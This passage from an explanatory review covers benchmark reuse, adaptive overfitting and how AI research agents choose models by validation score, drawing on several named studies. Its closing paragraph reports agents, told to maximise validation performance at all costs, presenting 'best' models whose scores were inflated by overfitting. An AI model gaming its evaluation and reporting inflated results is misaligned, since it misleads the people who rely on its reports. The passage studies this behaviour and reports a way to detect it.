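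A short prompt can carry only a little information about the validation set, so the description-length argument applies to the rebuilt model. The resulting bound is weak, allowing a gap of about 0.20 between validation error and true error for 32 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 and 5,000 validation examples. A second experiment gave a tighter bound by telling the agent only whether each model improved on its best so far. With 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, about 14 million sequences of answers could lead to the seventh improvement. By the finite-class argument, the validation error of that model is within about 0.047 of its true error, with 95 per cent confidence for all the improvements together. The agents did at least as well with this one-bit feedback as with full scores.

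Blum and Hardt's explanation is less reassuring for benchmarks that report many scores. Allouah and Duchi (2026) point out in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* that a model can set a record under one weighting of the criteria without setting an overall record. Suppose three models, submitted in that order, have error rates on two tasks of (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). If the leaderboard ranks only by average error, the third sets no record. If users can weight the tasks as they like, each model is best under some weighting, so every submission produces feedback.

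Allouah and Duchi proved that, for a fixed number of criteria, the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions k. Once the number of criteria reaches the order of log k, the test set must grow with √k in the worst case. They also attacked four language-model benchmarks with five to ten criteria. They used thousands of random rules that choose between two existing models for each question, then took a majority vote. When the leaderboard showed task scores for every submission that no earlier one beat on all tasks, the attacker's entry ranked first on the reused test data but not on fresh data in 95 per cent of trials. When the leaderboard showed only overall records, this happened in 49 per cent of trials. Allouah and Duchi do not know how often ordinary development exploits this weakness.

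### What AI agents lose when they choose by validation score

AI research agents make adaptive reuse much faster, because a language model can write, run and revise machine-learning code continuously. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan et al., 2025) tested such agents on MLE-bench, a set of past Kaggle competitions. Improving how the agents search raised the share of attempts that would have won a medal from 39.6 to 47.7 per cent on a smaller version of the benchmark. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin et al., 2026) reports that choosing the final submission by test score instead of validation score would have raised the medal rate in the earlier work by 9 to 13 percentage points. Nobody can choose this way in a real competition, but poor selection lowered the medal rate by about as much as better search raised it.

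Toledo and colleagues had attributed the loss to overfitting, since results got worse when agents searched for longer. Hambardzumyan and colleagues suspected noise instead, because the agents had computed their own scores, with changing splits of the data and sometimes with faulty code. Candidates evaluated on different splits are hard to compare. If two rules each have an error of 0.20 and disagree on 4 per cent of inputs, the difference between their measured errors has a standard deviation of about 0.006 on the same 1,000 validation examples, but about 0.018 on two separate sets of 1,000. A worse rule therefore wins by luck far more often when the sets are separate.

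To test this, Hambardzumyan and colleagues fixed one split for all candidates, with 80 per cent of the labelled data for training, 10 per cent for guiding the search and 10 per cent for the final choice. A separate program computed the scores, and the agents never saw the labels outside the training set. The table gives the average percentile the agents would have reached among human competitors across 30 competitions, with standard errors of about 3 to 4 points.

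| Evaluation | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agents compute their own scores | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed, hidden split | 71.8 | 76.0 |

With the fixed split, results no longer got worse over time. Choosing the final submission by the data that had guided the search was almost as good as choosing it by the untouched 10 per cent, which is evidence against serious overfitting. The submission with the best test score was still about 4 percentile points better. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not separate the effect of fixed splits from that of hidden labels or more reliable code. Hambardzumyan and colleagues warn that overfitting may become a problem as agents get more computing power.

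Agents can overfit when their instructions and access encourage it. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents access to the validation data and told them to maximise validation performance at all costs. In 38 of the 102 cases where an agent reported a new best model, the model performed more than 10 per cent better on the validation data than on data the agent had never seen. This advantage disappeared when a new agent tried to reproduce the model from a short prompt. Using failure to reproduce as a test for overfitting identified every overfitted model, but wrongly flagged 9 per cent of the others.
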